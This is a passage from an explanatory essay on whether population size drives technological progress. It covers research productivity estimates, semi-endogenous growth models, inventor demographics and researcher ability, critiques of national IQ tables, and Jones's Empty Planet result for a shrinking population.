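Students who saw four planes usually had one that flew further than the single plane other students saw. They favoured the better designs but copied less accurately. Fay and colleagues suspect that four designs were too much to hold in mind at once, or that students spoiled good planes by mixing them with others.

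Derex and Mesoudi object that nobody in this experiment could choose to study only the best plane, whereas in Henrich's model a larger group helps because people can choose the best example to learn from. Fay and colleagues had prevented this to separate the effect of numbers from the effect of choice. Together, the experiments suggest that a larger group helps when people can easily tell who is best and ignore everyone else, but can hurt when they have to sort through everything. None involved more than 16 people learning from one another, so they provide little evidence about the size of the effect in a town or a country.

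### Numbers and contact

The sea reduced both the number of people the Tasmanians could learn from and their contact with people who did things differently. In the early models, these two factors have much the same effect, because a visitor from another group is one more person to copy. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* separates them in a simulation of the last 120,000 years. Population size correlated with cultural complexity at 0.27 when groups seldom adopted one another's practices and at 0.47 when they often did. Groups that exchanged practices at least as fast as they lost them could keep useful ones even when bad conditions had reduced the population.

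More contact can also hinder innovation. Many inventions combine existing ones, and people who all learn from one another tend to settle on the same methods, which leaves them with less to combine. Derex and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which people could either improve a solution step by step or combine solutions that had developed along different lines. Fully connected groups progressed faster at first, but partly connected groups kept more variety and eventually produced more complex results.

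Too little contact also slows progress, because isolated groups forget things. In models that include both this forgetting and the loss of variety that eventually comes with more contact, progress is fastest with a moderate amount of contact. A larger population reduces the risk of forgetting at any level of contact. The best amount of contact probably depends on the skill. Derex and Mesoudi suggest that a hard craft may need many teachers and repeated lessons, whereas an easy trick can spread through an occasional meeting.

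Human societies have long had an unusual amount of contact. Studies of two hunter-gatherer peoples suggest that a person deals with more than 300 adults of the same sex in a lifetime, while a male chimpanzee deals with about 20 other males. Hunter-gatherers also live in small bands that visit one another, which may preserve some variety between bands. However, researchers have mostly recorded who meets whom rather than who learns what from whom.

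Kremer's ranking of the regions could therefore reflect variety between societies more than the number of people. The Old World had the most people, but it also had the most distinct societies, many of them in occasional contact through trade, migration and war. Tasmania had a few thousand people who, according to Henrich, were fairly well connected with one another but with nobody else.

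## Research statistics since the 1930s

Kremer had to treat everyone alive as a potential inventor, because nobody counted inventors in the distant past. For the United States since the 1930s, economists can estimate how much research people did and compare it with how fast technology advanced.

### Measuring research productivity

Research productivity is growth in technology divided by the number of researchers. Economists usually measure a whole economy's technology by total factor productivity, the output per combined unit of labour and capital. They often estimate the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of a skilled worker. A country that spends $200 billion when such a worker earns $100,000 has the equivalent of 2 million researchers. If that number rises to 8 million while technology keeps growing by 1 per cent a year, research productivity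 falls by three-quarters.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found this pattern in the US economy as a whole and almost everywhere else they looked. US research effort grew an average of 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015, according to an estimate cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). At that rate, the number of researchers grows about nineteenfold in seventy years. If λ were 1 and β were zero, productivity growth would have risen nineteenfold too, but it stayed level or fell.

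The US figures imply a β of about 3.1 if λ is 1, or 2.4 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work and λ is 3/4. A β of 3 means that each time technology doubles, a further gain of 1 per cent takes eight times as much research (2³).

### Chips, crops and medicine

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It held from 1971 to 2010, a steady growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. But Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

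Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 94 per cent, yet β for chips is only about 0.2 because the fall was spread over nearly twenty doublings of chip density. At that value, each doubling makes the next one 15 per cent harder, and nearly twenty such increases multiply to a factor of about 15, close to the 18 that Bloom and colleagues found.

Corn and soybeans are at the other extreme, with a β of around 6 or 7. Bloom and colleagues also studied cotton, wheat and individual firms, and compared medical research effort with progress in reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. Most of these estimates lie between those for chips and corn.

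Part of the dispute over such figures is about what it means for ideas to get "harder" to find. An essay published by the OECD uses US corn as an example. Between 1980 and 2008 agricultural research stayed roughly constant, while yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre a year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. Annual growth therefore slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 per cent. Ideas got harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' definition, which uses percentage growth, but critics who measure the gain in bushels would disagree.

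If constant research yields a constant gain in bushels, β in the idea equation is exactly 1, so the choice of definition matters only when β is between 0 and 1. The estimate of β for the whole US economy is 3, so even gains of a fixed absolute size are getting harder to make.

The corn example also shows how much β depends on which research one counts. If research was constant, β was 1. For β to have been 6 over the same years, research on corn would have had to grow more than sevenfold.

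### The semi-endogenous growth rule

If β is above zero, there is a limit to how fast technology can keep growing. With the number of researchers, R, in place of N, the idea equation is

growth rate of A = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

This growth rate stays constant only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting these equal gives

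growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

If the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, with λ at 1 and β at 3, technology grows by a third of 1 per cent a year and takes about 208 years to double. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology still improves, but more and more slowly. Since researchers cannot outnumber the population, lasting growth in technology needs a growing population. Economists call models with this property semi-endogenous.

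Research efficiency, α, does not appear in the rule. If every researcher became twice as productive, technology would grow faster for a while and end up about 26 per cent above its old path (the cube root of 2 is 1.26), but its growth rate would then return to its old value. Doubling the number of researchers once would have the same effect. A recent model of this type, in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), gives a similar result for saving and for the share of resources that goes to research.

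Growth can be slow to return to its old rate. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, considers an economy whose technology is growing by 2 per cent a year when its long-run rate is 1 per cent. With β at 3, growth takes 14 years to fall halfway to the long-run rate, and with β at 0.2, the value for chips, it takes 203 years. By the same formula, if growth in the number of researchers drops from 3 to 1 per cent a year and β is 3, growth in technology eventually falls from 1 per cent to a third of 1 per cent, but the first half of that fall takes about 29 years.

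Jones warns against applying the rule to individual countries because, as Kremer pointed out in the case of Belgium, small countries use ideas from all over the world.

### Jones's breakdown of US growth

The number of researchers is the population multiplied by the share of people who do research. When that share rises, the number of researchers can grow much faster than the population.

Suppose the population grows by 1 per cent a year and the research share by 2 per cent. The number of researchers grows by about 3 per cent a year, and technology by 1 per cent if λ is 1 and β is 3. If population growth then stops but the research share starts rising by 3 per cent a year, technology keeps growing at the same rate. A share that starts at 0.5 per cent can grow at this pace for a century and still be below 10 per cent, but it eventually has to stop rising because other work needs people too.

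Jones estimates that something like this happened in the United States. He divides the growth in income per person since 1950, about 2 per cent a year, as follows.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of workers and other resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

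Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and each additional year makes a worker about 5 to 7 per cent more productive. The share of people in work rose from around 55 to 62 per cent as more women took jobs. The figure for better allocation mostly reflects less discrimination against women and Black Americans, which let more people do the work they were best at. Jones calls this figure very uncertain, partly because another study found that allocation in manufacturing had worsened.

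Every source of income growth except population growth has a limit. For example, the share of young Americans who finish high school or college has barely changed since the 1990s. If the other four sources stopped contributing and the population kept growing as before, income growth would eventually fall from 2 to about 0.3 per cent a year.

Jones thinks better-educated researchers could make up for slower growth in their number only temporarily. Twenty years of schooling makes a researcher more productive, but if the next generation also gets twenty years, it gains no further advantage. For researchers' quality to keep growing exponentially, children whose parents had twice as much knowledge and skill would have to learn twice as much in each hour of school. He sees essentially no evidence that they do.

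The division between research share and population is the weakest part of the breakdown, because Jones did not measure it. He put the contribution of new ideas at 1 percentage point, assumed that λ/β was one-third and that the workforce grew by 1 per cent a year, and concluded that the research share must have grown by 2 per cent a year. If λ/β were one-half, population growth and the rise in the research share would each contribute 0.5 points. One-third is close to the ratio of 0.38 implied by *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), in which he and John Fernald estimated that ideas had grown by 1.61 per cent a year and the number of researchers by 4.2 per cent.

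### Modern estimates and the historical acceleration

In the Malthusian regime, the population growth rate is proportional to N^(λ−sβ). The exponent appeared to be about 1 in Kremer's data, but the modern estimate of β gives lower values, which the table shows for three estimates of land's share, s.

| Land's share (s) | λ − sβ, with λ = 1 and β = 3 | Effect of a doubled population on its growth rate |
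|---|---|---|
| 0.1, Kremer's figure for an economy with capital | 0.7 | Rises by 62% |
| 1/3, Kremer's main example | 0 | No change |
| 0.7, the estimate for England before 1870 | −1.1 | Falls by 53% |

These calculations apply a β from the modern United States to societies that left no research statistics. When s is one-third or more, they imply that population growth could not have accelerated. Growth did accelerate, at least after 1650, so some part of the combination must be wrong for the past.

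Much of the conflict comes from whom economists count as researchers. Kremer counted the whole population, which grew by about 1 per cent a year, and got a β of 3/5. Bloom and colleagues counted only R&D, which grew more than four times as fast while technology advanced no faster, so they needed a much higher β. Both results could be right if the share of people who had time to invent also rose in the past, as towns and skilled trades grew. For example, if the number of inventors grew with the square of the population, λ would in effect be 2, and the exponent would be 1 even with β at 3 and s at one-third.

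Modern statistics may also overstate how fast research has grown, because early records leave out many mechanics and farmers who improved their tools without an R&D budget. If research effort had actually grown by 2 per cent a year instead of 4.3, β would be about 1.4 instead of 3.1. With s at one-third, the exponent would then be about 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for world output.

Alternatively, β may have been lower in the past. When an old technology becomes hard to improve, people can start a new one, and early farmers had whole species left to domesticate. But β is high for corn and soybeans, which counts against this explanation because carrying capacity depended mainly on farming.

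People may also have become better at finding ideas, through writing, printing and organised science. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a post on the Progress Forum, infers from the long acceleration that such improvements have generally outpaced the growing difficulty. They would raise α in the idea equation, which could reconcile a high β with history. But they would also weaken Kremer's case, because the number of people would then explain less of the acceleration.

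### Models that deny the rule

The economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model had a β of zero, so growth should have risen with the number of researchers. When it did not, several economists proposed that β is zero within each line of products, while the number of product lines grows along with research. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten on each. If both numbers double, each product still has ten researchers and improves as fast as before. Growth then stays constant whether or not the population is growing. In such a model, a smaller population could have fewer products and keep the same rate of progress.

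Chips and corn are each close to a single product line, and ideas got harder to find in both. Jones says Bloom and colleagues studied such cases partly to test this class of models, and that the results cast doubt on the models.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* avoids the rule in another way, with a formula that makes the growth rate of technology proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Under this formula, ideas never get harder to find, but additional researchers add very little. With a simple head count, an increase from 1 million to 19 million researchers raises growth by only about a fifth, which would be hard to notice in noisy productivity figures. The formula and the semi-endogenous rule fit much of the same history, but if the number of researchers stayed constant, growth would continue at the same rate under the formula and fade towards zero under the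 rule. The corn yields fit the rule better, because their growth rate fell while research stayed constant.

### Doubts about counting researchers

Jones suspects that the statistics miss a lot of research, such as the work of starting a new kind of business. It is also unclear how much German, Japanese or Chinese research to count when explaining American growth. The average ability of researchers may have fallen as the profession grew, which would lower output per researcher even if ideas had not become harder to find.

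Researchers also need equipment. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, estimated how US patent applications between 1968 and 2019 depended on research workers and research capital, such as laboratories and computers. They found that workers and capital are poor substitutes for each other, so adding one without the other has limited effect. They also found that the productivity of research workers rose by about 1 per cent a year. They conclude that research capital is scarce and that ideas are not getting harder to find. If they are right, investment in research capital could partly offset a fall in the number of researchers.

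### Fort and colleagues on patents and growth

Bloom and colleagues inferred the difficulty of finding ideas from productivity growth, which also depends on what firms do with ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues examined the finding and the use of ideas separately in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first released in 2025). They matched US patents to census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021. Their data show the familiar divergence, with R&D spending roughly tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

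The number of patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for inflation, rose by about half. It fell slightly among publicly traded firms, which helps explain why earlier studies were more pessimistic, since many used only those firms. A firm that increased its R&D by 10 per cent got about 2.5 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5 per cent more by the 2010s.

The same pattern could appear if patents had become easier to get, so Fort and colleagues also looked at patent quality. They counted citations by other firms and "breakthroughs", patents whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both rose per dollar of R&D, although breakthroughs surged during the internet boom of the 1990s and then dropped sharply before starting to recover.

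The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken either. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. The growth that remained after allowing for each firm's patents, size and age did decline after the early 1990s. Patenting firms in general shared this decline, so the slowdown seems to lie in the wider economy. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because very large companies keep rivals from using theirs, but they do not test this explanation.

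Fort and colleagues' results conflict with those of Bloom and colleagues less than the title suggests, because the two teams define productivity differently. Suppose a country has 1,000 patents and adds 50 a year, and later has 4,000 and adds 200 a year. Its stock grows by 5 per cent a year both times. If R&D spending tripled in the meantime, patents per dollar rose by a third, while the growth rate per dollar fell by two-thirds. Ideas got easier to find by Fort and colleagues' measure and harder by Bloom and colleagues'.

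Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents each year do not necessarily mean a higher growth rate. They add that the US stock of patents grew faster over the period, which is evidence against a steady decline. But if λ is 1, β could be zero only if the stock's growth rate had tripled, as R&D did.

If large companies are holding back the spread of ideas, stronger competition could raise growth without any additional researchers. That would be a reason to worry less about population, but only until the obstacles to the spread of ideas were removed. Fort and colleagues found that firms that spent more on research still got more patents, so their findings give no reason to think that doing less research would be harmless.

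Patents are also only one measure of ideas, and firms keep many inventions secret. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five measures of research productivity and notes that they follow different trends. For instance, the number of scientific publications has grown enormously over the past century, while measures of breakthroughs and of how much new work displaces older work have flattened.

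## Ability, education and access to research

Counts of researchers, like Kremer's counts of whole populations, treat everyone as equally likely to find a new idea. In practice few people invent anything. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023), in *Parental Education and Invention*, followed about 1.45 million Finns born between 1953 and 1981, and only 9,844 of them had become inventors on a patent by 2013. The research share in Jones's breakdown of US growth depends on both ability and access:

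researchers = N × (share of people able to do research) × (share of those people who reach research)

How far better access can make up for a fall in N depends on how much talent is now going to waste.

### Who becomes an inventor

Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked the patents of 1.2 million American inventors to tax records. Children whose parents were in the top 1 per cent of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children whose parents earned less than the median. The study also used test scores from New York City schools. Maths scores at about age eight accounted for just under a third of the gap in invention rates between children from richer and poorer families. Scores from later years accounted for more of it, which suggests that poorer children fell behind during school.

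Contact with inventors in childhood also seems to matter. Among adults living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those who grew up in Minneapolis, where many firms make medical devices, in medical devices. A general talent for invention would not explain why people favour the technology of their home town. Girls were also more likely to invent in a particular field if women in the area where they grew up had invented in it.

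Bell and colleagues calculate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from families in the bottom four-fifths by income invented at the same rate as white men from the top fifth. This is an upper limit, since some of those people would prefer other work whatever their opportunities. The gain would also be a one-time one. With λ = 1 and β = 3, it would eventually raise technology to about 1.6 times its old path (the cube root of 4).

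Incomes are more equally distributed in Finland, and education there has been free through university for people born since the mid-1960s. Yet Aghion and colleagues found a similar pattern there, with children of the highest-paid parents about ten times as likely to invent as children of the lowest-paid. The link between parents' income and children's invention shrank greatly once they allowed for the parents' education.

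Educated parents might pass on their ability, so Aghion and colleagues used a influence on education that was unrelated to it, the distance from a parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was 19. People who live near a university are more likely to go to one. With this method, they found that having a parent with a master's degree made a child much more likely to become an inventor. University towns may be good for children in other ways too, so they allowed for local conditions and used new universities, whose locations had depended a good deal on chance. They estimate that the effect would be about a third smaller in families where neither parent had such a degree, so extending university education to those families would bring a smaller gain than the effect among existing graduates implies.

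In the early 1970s Finland replaced a system that sorted children into different kinds of school, some of which charged fees, with comprehensive schools for everyone. The effect of parents' education was much weaker among children who went through the new schools. Aghion and colleagues conclude that the reform reduced the number of "lost Einsteins and Marie Curies". That is a reasonable reading, although the effect would also have weakened if graduates' children had lost some of their advantage without other children gaining.

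Finnish men take an intelligence test when they begin military service, and one study used the scores to examine who becomes an inventor. In a 2017 version, which Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) quotes, IQ accounted for 66 per cent of the variation the model explained, and parental education for 16 per cent. Parental education was the largest factor for doctors (40 per cent) and lawyers (53 per cent). But an earlier draft, *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), attributes only 16.8 per cent to IQ and 81.7 per cent to the inventor's own education.

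The two results are compatible. Clever children tend to stay in education longer, so when a model includes their own schooling, much of the variation otherwise attributed to IQ is attributed to schooling instead. Both percentages refer only to the variation that the model explained, and both depend on the country. In a country where many clever children never finish school, family background would account for more of the differences in who invents, and IQ for less.

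The gap between men and women is even larger than the gap between rich and poor families might suggest. About 1.2 per cent of the Finnish men were inventors, against 0.15 per cent of the women. If women had invented at the same rate as men, there would have been nearly 80 per cent more inventors, enough to offset a 44 per cent fall in population.

### Mathematical talent in poor and rich countries

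Comparisons within Finland or the United States leave out most of the world's children. The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest, gives secondary-school pupils from many countries the same problems. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, used its results to compare people of equal measured talent. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Misallocation of International Math Talent* (2018), they followed the careers of thousands of contestants from 1981 to 2000. The more points contestants scored, the more likely they were to earn a doctorate in mathematics, to be heavily cited and even to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject.

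Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich countries. If opportunity explains the whole difference, giving them the same opportunities as contestants from rich countries would multiply their publications by about 1.5 and their citations by about 2.3.

A high score might itself lead to success, by raising a teenager's confidence or helping them get into a better university. Agarwal and Gaule say they cannot test this directly for scores, though they examine whether medals have such an effect. This possibility weakens the evidence that early talent predicts later achievement. It weakens the comparison between countries less, because contestants with equal scores had equal reason to be confident. If a good score led to more opportunities in rich countries, that would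 be a difference in access.

Some of the missing mathematicians may have become engineers or founded companies, so their talent was not necessarily wasted. But everyone in the sample had already found a teacher and a place on a national team. Children who never got that far do not appear in the figures, and poor countries probably have many more of them.

Where people train matters even among those who reach a doctorate. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* compares applicants to the economics doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom the admissions committee had ranked similarly. Among these applicants, graduates of eight elite schools produce 60 to 75 per cent more publications, weighted by impact, than comparable graduates of other American schools. Economics as a whole would gain less than this if everyone could attend an elite school, because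 the advantage is greatest in the five leading journals, which have limited space, so one author's success there partly comes at another's expense.

### Less able researchers on average

A country can also raise the share of its people in research by taking on those it would once have turned away. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that this has happened in the United States. Researchers rose from 0.6 per cent of the labour force in 1960 to 1.4 per cent in 2017, and their average ability fell by an estimated 49 per cent.

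On those figures, the number of researchers per thousand workers rose from 6 to 14, but the 14 did only as much research as about 7 researchers of the 1960 standard, so the research done per worker rose by about a fifth.

Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. People who left research had earned less than researchers who stayed, and people who moved into research had earned more than graduates who remained in other jobs. This suggests that the least committed researchers are also below average in ability. Earnings among researchers and other graduates also became more unequal after 1960, as they would if universities had begun to admit a wider range of people. Most of the estimated fall in researchers' average ability comes from this expansion of higher education. The share of graduates who do research declined, which by itself raised the average slightly.

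Pay is an imperfect measure of ability, and American earnings may have become more unequal for reasons unrelated to who goes to university. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) put the fall at 52.6 per cent between 1960 and 2021 in a newer version of their paper, and its appendix adds evidence that doesn't depend on pay. They compared two surveys of young Americans, begun in 1979 and 1997, that both included a test used by the armed forces. Scientists and engineers scored lower in the later survey, and their scores were more spread out, while other workers' scores hardly changed.

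Patent data show a similar pattern. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received roughly 40 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, allowing for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the newer inventors may have had less experience or more to learn before they could contribute. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato found that the average IQ of new doctoral students in Denmark dropped substantially when the government expanded doctoral places after 2002.

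Correcting for the fall in average ability lowers the estimate of β. Without the correction, Ekerdt and Wu's data imply a β of 1.8 when λ is 1. Their correction raises predicted long-run growth by a factor of 1.85, which is equivalent to reducing β to about 1. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, predicted long-run technological growth rises from 0.56 to about 1 per cent a year. Under the semi-endogenous rule, long-run growth is still zero if the population stops growing.

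The finding also makes a larger research share a weaker substitute for a larger population. If the population doubles and the research share stays the same, the additional researchers are as able on average as the existing ones. If the share doubles instead, they are usually less able, unless the increase comes from removing barriers that had kept out talented people. Bell and colleagues and Agarwal and Gaule found many such barriers, so the benefit of raising the research share depends heavily on how a country does it.

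### How long better access can offset a falling population

Suppose a country has 100 million people, of whom 1 million could do research well and 100,000 do. The population then falls by 20 per cent, while the share of able people who become researchers doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. The country now has 800,000 able people, and its number of researchers has risen by 60 per cent to 160,000.

If the population goes on falling and the share stays at 20 per cent, the number of researchers is back to 100,000 when the population reaches 50 million, because doubling the share exactly offsets halving the population. With the population shrinking by a rate d each year, this takes

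ln(1.6) / −ln(1 − d)

years from the time when there were 160,000 researchers. If the new researchers are only half as productive as the old ones, the 160,000 are worth 120,000 of the old standard, and 1.2 replaces 1.6 in the formula.

| Further population decline per year | Years until research effort is back to its starting level | The same if new researchers are half as productive | Years until technology growth is back to 1 per cent |
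|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94 | 36 | 11 |
| 1% | 47 | 18 | 10 |
| 2% | 23 | 9 | 8 |

The last column assumes that all researchers are equally productive, that λ is 1 and β is 3, and that 100,000 researchers would have made technology grow by 1 per cent a year at the start. The 160,000 researchers would at first produce growth of 1.6 per cent a year, but every advance makes the next one harder. Growth would be back to 1 per cent after about 12 years even if the population stopped falling. If β were 1 and the population fell by 1 per cent a year, it would take about 21 years.

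Better access therefore sustains the number of researchers for much longer than it sustains the rate of progress, though the country keeps the technology it has gained. The country gains more by acting early, since doubling the share before the population fell would have produced 200,000 researchers. Bakhtizin (2026), in *As populations fall, nations that can tap human potential will succeed*, similarly argues for educating people while working-age generations are still large.

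The country could double the share twice more, to 40 and then 80 per cent, before it ran out of able people. At a decline of 1 per cent a year, each doubling keeps the number of researchers from falling for about 69 years, so all three would last about two centuries. For the world as a whole, the starting share may well be below 10 per cent. *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* (Kenny, 2023) argues that continued rapid progress will require much less discrimination worldwide in who gets the chance to innovate. But education has limits as a substitute for people. In his summary for the Center for Global Development, Kenny expects very high levels of schooling to bring diminishing returns.

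### Test scores and national growth

If ability and schooling matter as much as population size, countries whose pupils learn more should grow faster. Hanushek and Woessmann (2009), in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, put several decades of international school tests on a common scale and compared the results with economic growth. Among 50 countries between 1960 and 2000, income per person grew about 2 percentage points a year faster where average scores were one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation is a big difference, equal to 100 points on the scale of PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds.

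Good schools might result from growth rather than cause it, because richer countries can spend more on them. Or honest government might improve both schools and the economy. Hanushek and Woessmann tried to rule out such explanations in three ways. They used features of school systems as instrumental variables, on the assumption that these features affect growth only through what pupils learn. They also compared immigrants to the United States who were educated in their home country with immigrants from the same country who were educated in American schools. They found that the home country's test scores strongly affected the earnings of the first group. Finally, they found that in countries whose scores improved over time, growth sped up relative to other countries.

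Each test has a weakness. A country that organises its schools well may organise much else well, so school institutions could be linked to growth in ways other than through education. The comparison of immigrants is more convincing, but it concerns the effect of schooling on a person's pay and gives little evidence on whether better-educated people produce new ideas that benefit everyone. The number of countries is small, and some took their first tests near the end of the period in which growth was measured. In *A New Global Policy Regime Founded on Invalid Statistics?* (2017), Komatsu and Rappleye compared scores with growth in later years and found a much weaker relation. Hanushek and Woessmann presented the association as causal in their 2009 abstract, but in the version published in the *Journal of Economic Growth* (2012) they claimed only to "narrow the range of plausible interpretations".

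Hanushek and Woessmann also found that the share of pupils with basic skills and the share of very high performers each had a separate effect on growth, and that each strengthened the other's effect. High performers had a larger effect in poorer countries. Those countries grow mainly by adopting technology from elsewhere, so the result probably has more to do with using existing ideas, as in Kremer's example of Belgium, than with discovering new ones.

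### National IQ tables

Some writers on growth use tables of average national IQ in place of school tests. The best-known tables began with Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen's *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002). They are far less reliable than the international school tests, which examine planned samples of pupils in each country.

Lynn and Vanhanen listed national IQs for 185 countries but had test results for only 81. They estimated the rest from neighbouring or similar countries. Neighbours also tend to have similar incomes, so this method creates some of the correlation between IQ and wealth in the data. Many of the test results came from small groups that did not represent their country. For example, the figure for Equatorial Guinea came from a few dozen children in a Spanish home for children with developmental disabilities.

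The choice of studies was another problem. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average IQ for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas (2010) reviewed the published studies using explicit inclusion rules and arrived at about 82 on British norms. Because the choice of studies alone shifted the average by more than 10 points, the tables cannot support fine comparisons between countries.

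Even a well-measured average IQ would not reveal a population's inborn ability. IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain, as schooling, nutrition and familiarity with tests improved. For this reason, Aghion and colleagues had to rescale the Finnish scores separately for each year of conscripts. Two countries tested 40 years apart could differ by 12 points solely because of when they were tested.

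### Could larger populations evolve to be more inventive?

Human ability has changed over a million years. *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins, 2013) notes that Kremer's data begin before *Homo sapiens* existed, and that the typical volume of the human skull has grown from around 900 to 1,350 cubic centimetres since the start of those data.

Collins, Baer and Weber, in a working paper of the same name, therefore added evolution to Kremer's model. They use the term "innovative potential" for any inherited trait that helps people produce new ideas, such as intelligence, patience or willingness to take risks. A larger population has more mutations, including more of the rare ones that raise this potential. In their model, population growth is proportional to the number of people multiplied by their average potential, and both rise over time.

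Populations recover faster from disasters in the model with evolution than in Kremer's model. In Kremer's model, if a change in climate halves a population, it grows as slowly as it did when it was last that size. In the model with evolution, the survivors are more inventive than their ancestors were, so they grow faster than the earlier population of the same size. Evolution also contributes less and less to the acceleration of population growth, because people with greater potential have more ideas but no more mutations than anyone else. By the time population growth takes off, nearly all of the further acceleration comes from the number of people.

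The weakest part of the model is its assumption that inventors have an advantage. A trait spreads by natural selection only if its carriers leave more descendants, but neighbours can copy an invention and benefit as much as the inventor. Collins admits that the first version of the model doesn't solve this problem and only suggests that inventors gain prestige or keep secrets. A second version assumes that inventive people are also better at using new techniques, which solves the problem only if the assumption is true.

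The basic model also assumes that useful mutations spread through the population immediately. By a standard formula from population genetics, a mutation that gives its carriers 1 per cent more surviving children takes about 2,900 generations, or more than 70,000 years, to spread through a population of a million. Collins and his co-authors tried versions with a delay and found that the main results held. But nobody has measured innovative potential in past populations, and the best proxy, brain size, fits the theory poorly. Human brains had reached about their present size by 200,000 years ago, when there were very few people, and did not keep growing as the population rose into the billions.

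## What growth models predict for a shrinking population

Most growth models assume a constant or growing population. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) works out what the same models predict if the population shrinks permanently. They predict that technology and income per person approach a ceiling while the population falls towards zero, which Jones calls the Empty Planet result. The name echoes that of a 2019 book in which Bricker and Ibbitson argued that world population may start to shrink.

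### How the ceiling arises

Jones leaves out land, so income per person is simply A, and he lets everyone produce goods and ideas at the same time. The population shrinks at a constant rate η (eta), so after t years it is

N = N₀ × e^(−ηt)

where N₀ is today's population.

In the simplest case β is 0 and λ is 1, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Suppose technology now grows by 1 per cent a year and the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year. Technology grows by 1 per cent this year, 0.99 per cent next year, about 0.98 per cent the year after, and so on. All this future growth adds up to g/η, where g is today's growth rate. Here the total is 100 per cent, which continuous compounding turns into a factor of e, or about 2.7:

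final income = today's income × e^(g/η)

If β is above zero, each advance also makes the next one harder. Putting the shrinking population into the idea equation and moving the terms in A to one side gives

A^(β−1) × (change in A per year) = α × N₀^λ × e^(−ληt)

Integrating both sides from today, when technology is A₀, to year t gives

(A/A₀)^β = 1 + (βg/λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt))

The last term fades to nothing as the years pass, which leaves

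final income = today's income × (1 + βg/λη)^(1/β)

Jones uses two pairs of values that roughly fit US research statistics: β = 3 with λ = 1, and β = 2 with λ = 3/4. For a current technology growth rate of 1 per cent a year, the table shows final income as a multiple of today's and the number of years until technology is halfway to its ceiling.

| Values | Final income, population falling 1% a year | Years to halfway | Final income, population falling 0.5% a year | Years to halfway |
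|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, λ = 1 | 2.7 | 97 | 7.4 | 252 |
| β = 2, λ = 3/4 | 1.9 | 73 | 2.5 | 133 |
| β = 3, λ = 1 | 1.6 | 49 | 1.9 | 86 |

Jones gives halfway times of 85 to 133 years for the estimated values of β and about 250 years for a β of zero. He presents them with the final incomes for a 1 per cent decline, but his formula produces those times only for a decline of 0.5 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, progress runs out considerably sooner than he suggests.

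Income in this model stagnates but never falls. After 500 years of decline at 1 per cent a year, the population would have shrunk from today's 8.3 billion to about 56 million, but people would still know everything earlier generations had discovered. If β is 3, they would be about 60 per cent richer than people are now, and their income would hardly be growing.

If the population stays constant, income grows without such a ceiling, even though people find new ideas at a slowing rate. The next table compares three populations with β at 3, λ at 1 and technology initially growing by 1 per cent a year.

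| Years from now | Income if population grows 1% a year | Income if population is constant | Income if population shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 7.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

After a century, people in the shrinking population are only about 10 per cent poorer than they would be in a constant one. The large differences come later, and the largest are unrealistic, because a population growing by 1 per cent a year would reach about 180 trillion after a thousand years. Jones can ignore this because his model has no land and so no carrying capacity. The realistic comparison is between the last two columns.

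Jones points out that a family sees nothing special in the difference between having slightly more than two children and slightly fewer, but over many generations it determines whether the population grows without limit or disappears. Japan's population decline alone would not stop its incomes from growing, because ideas circulate between countries.

### When parents choose how many children to have

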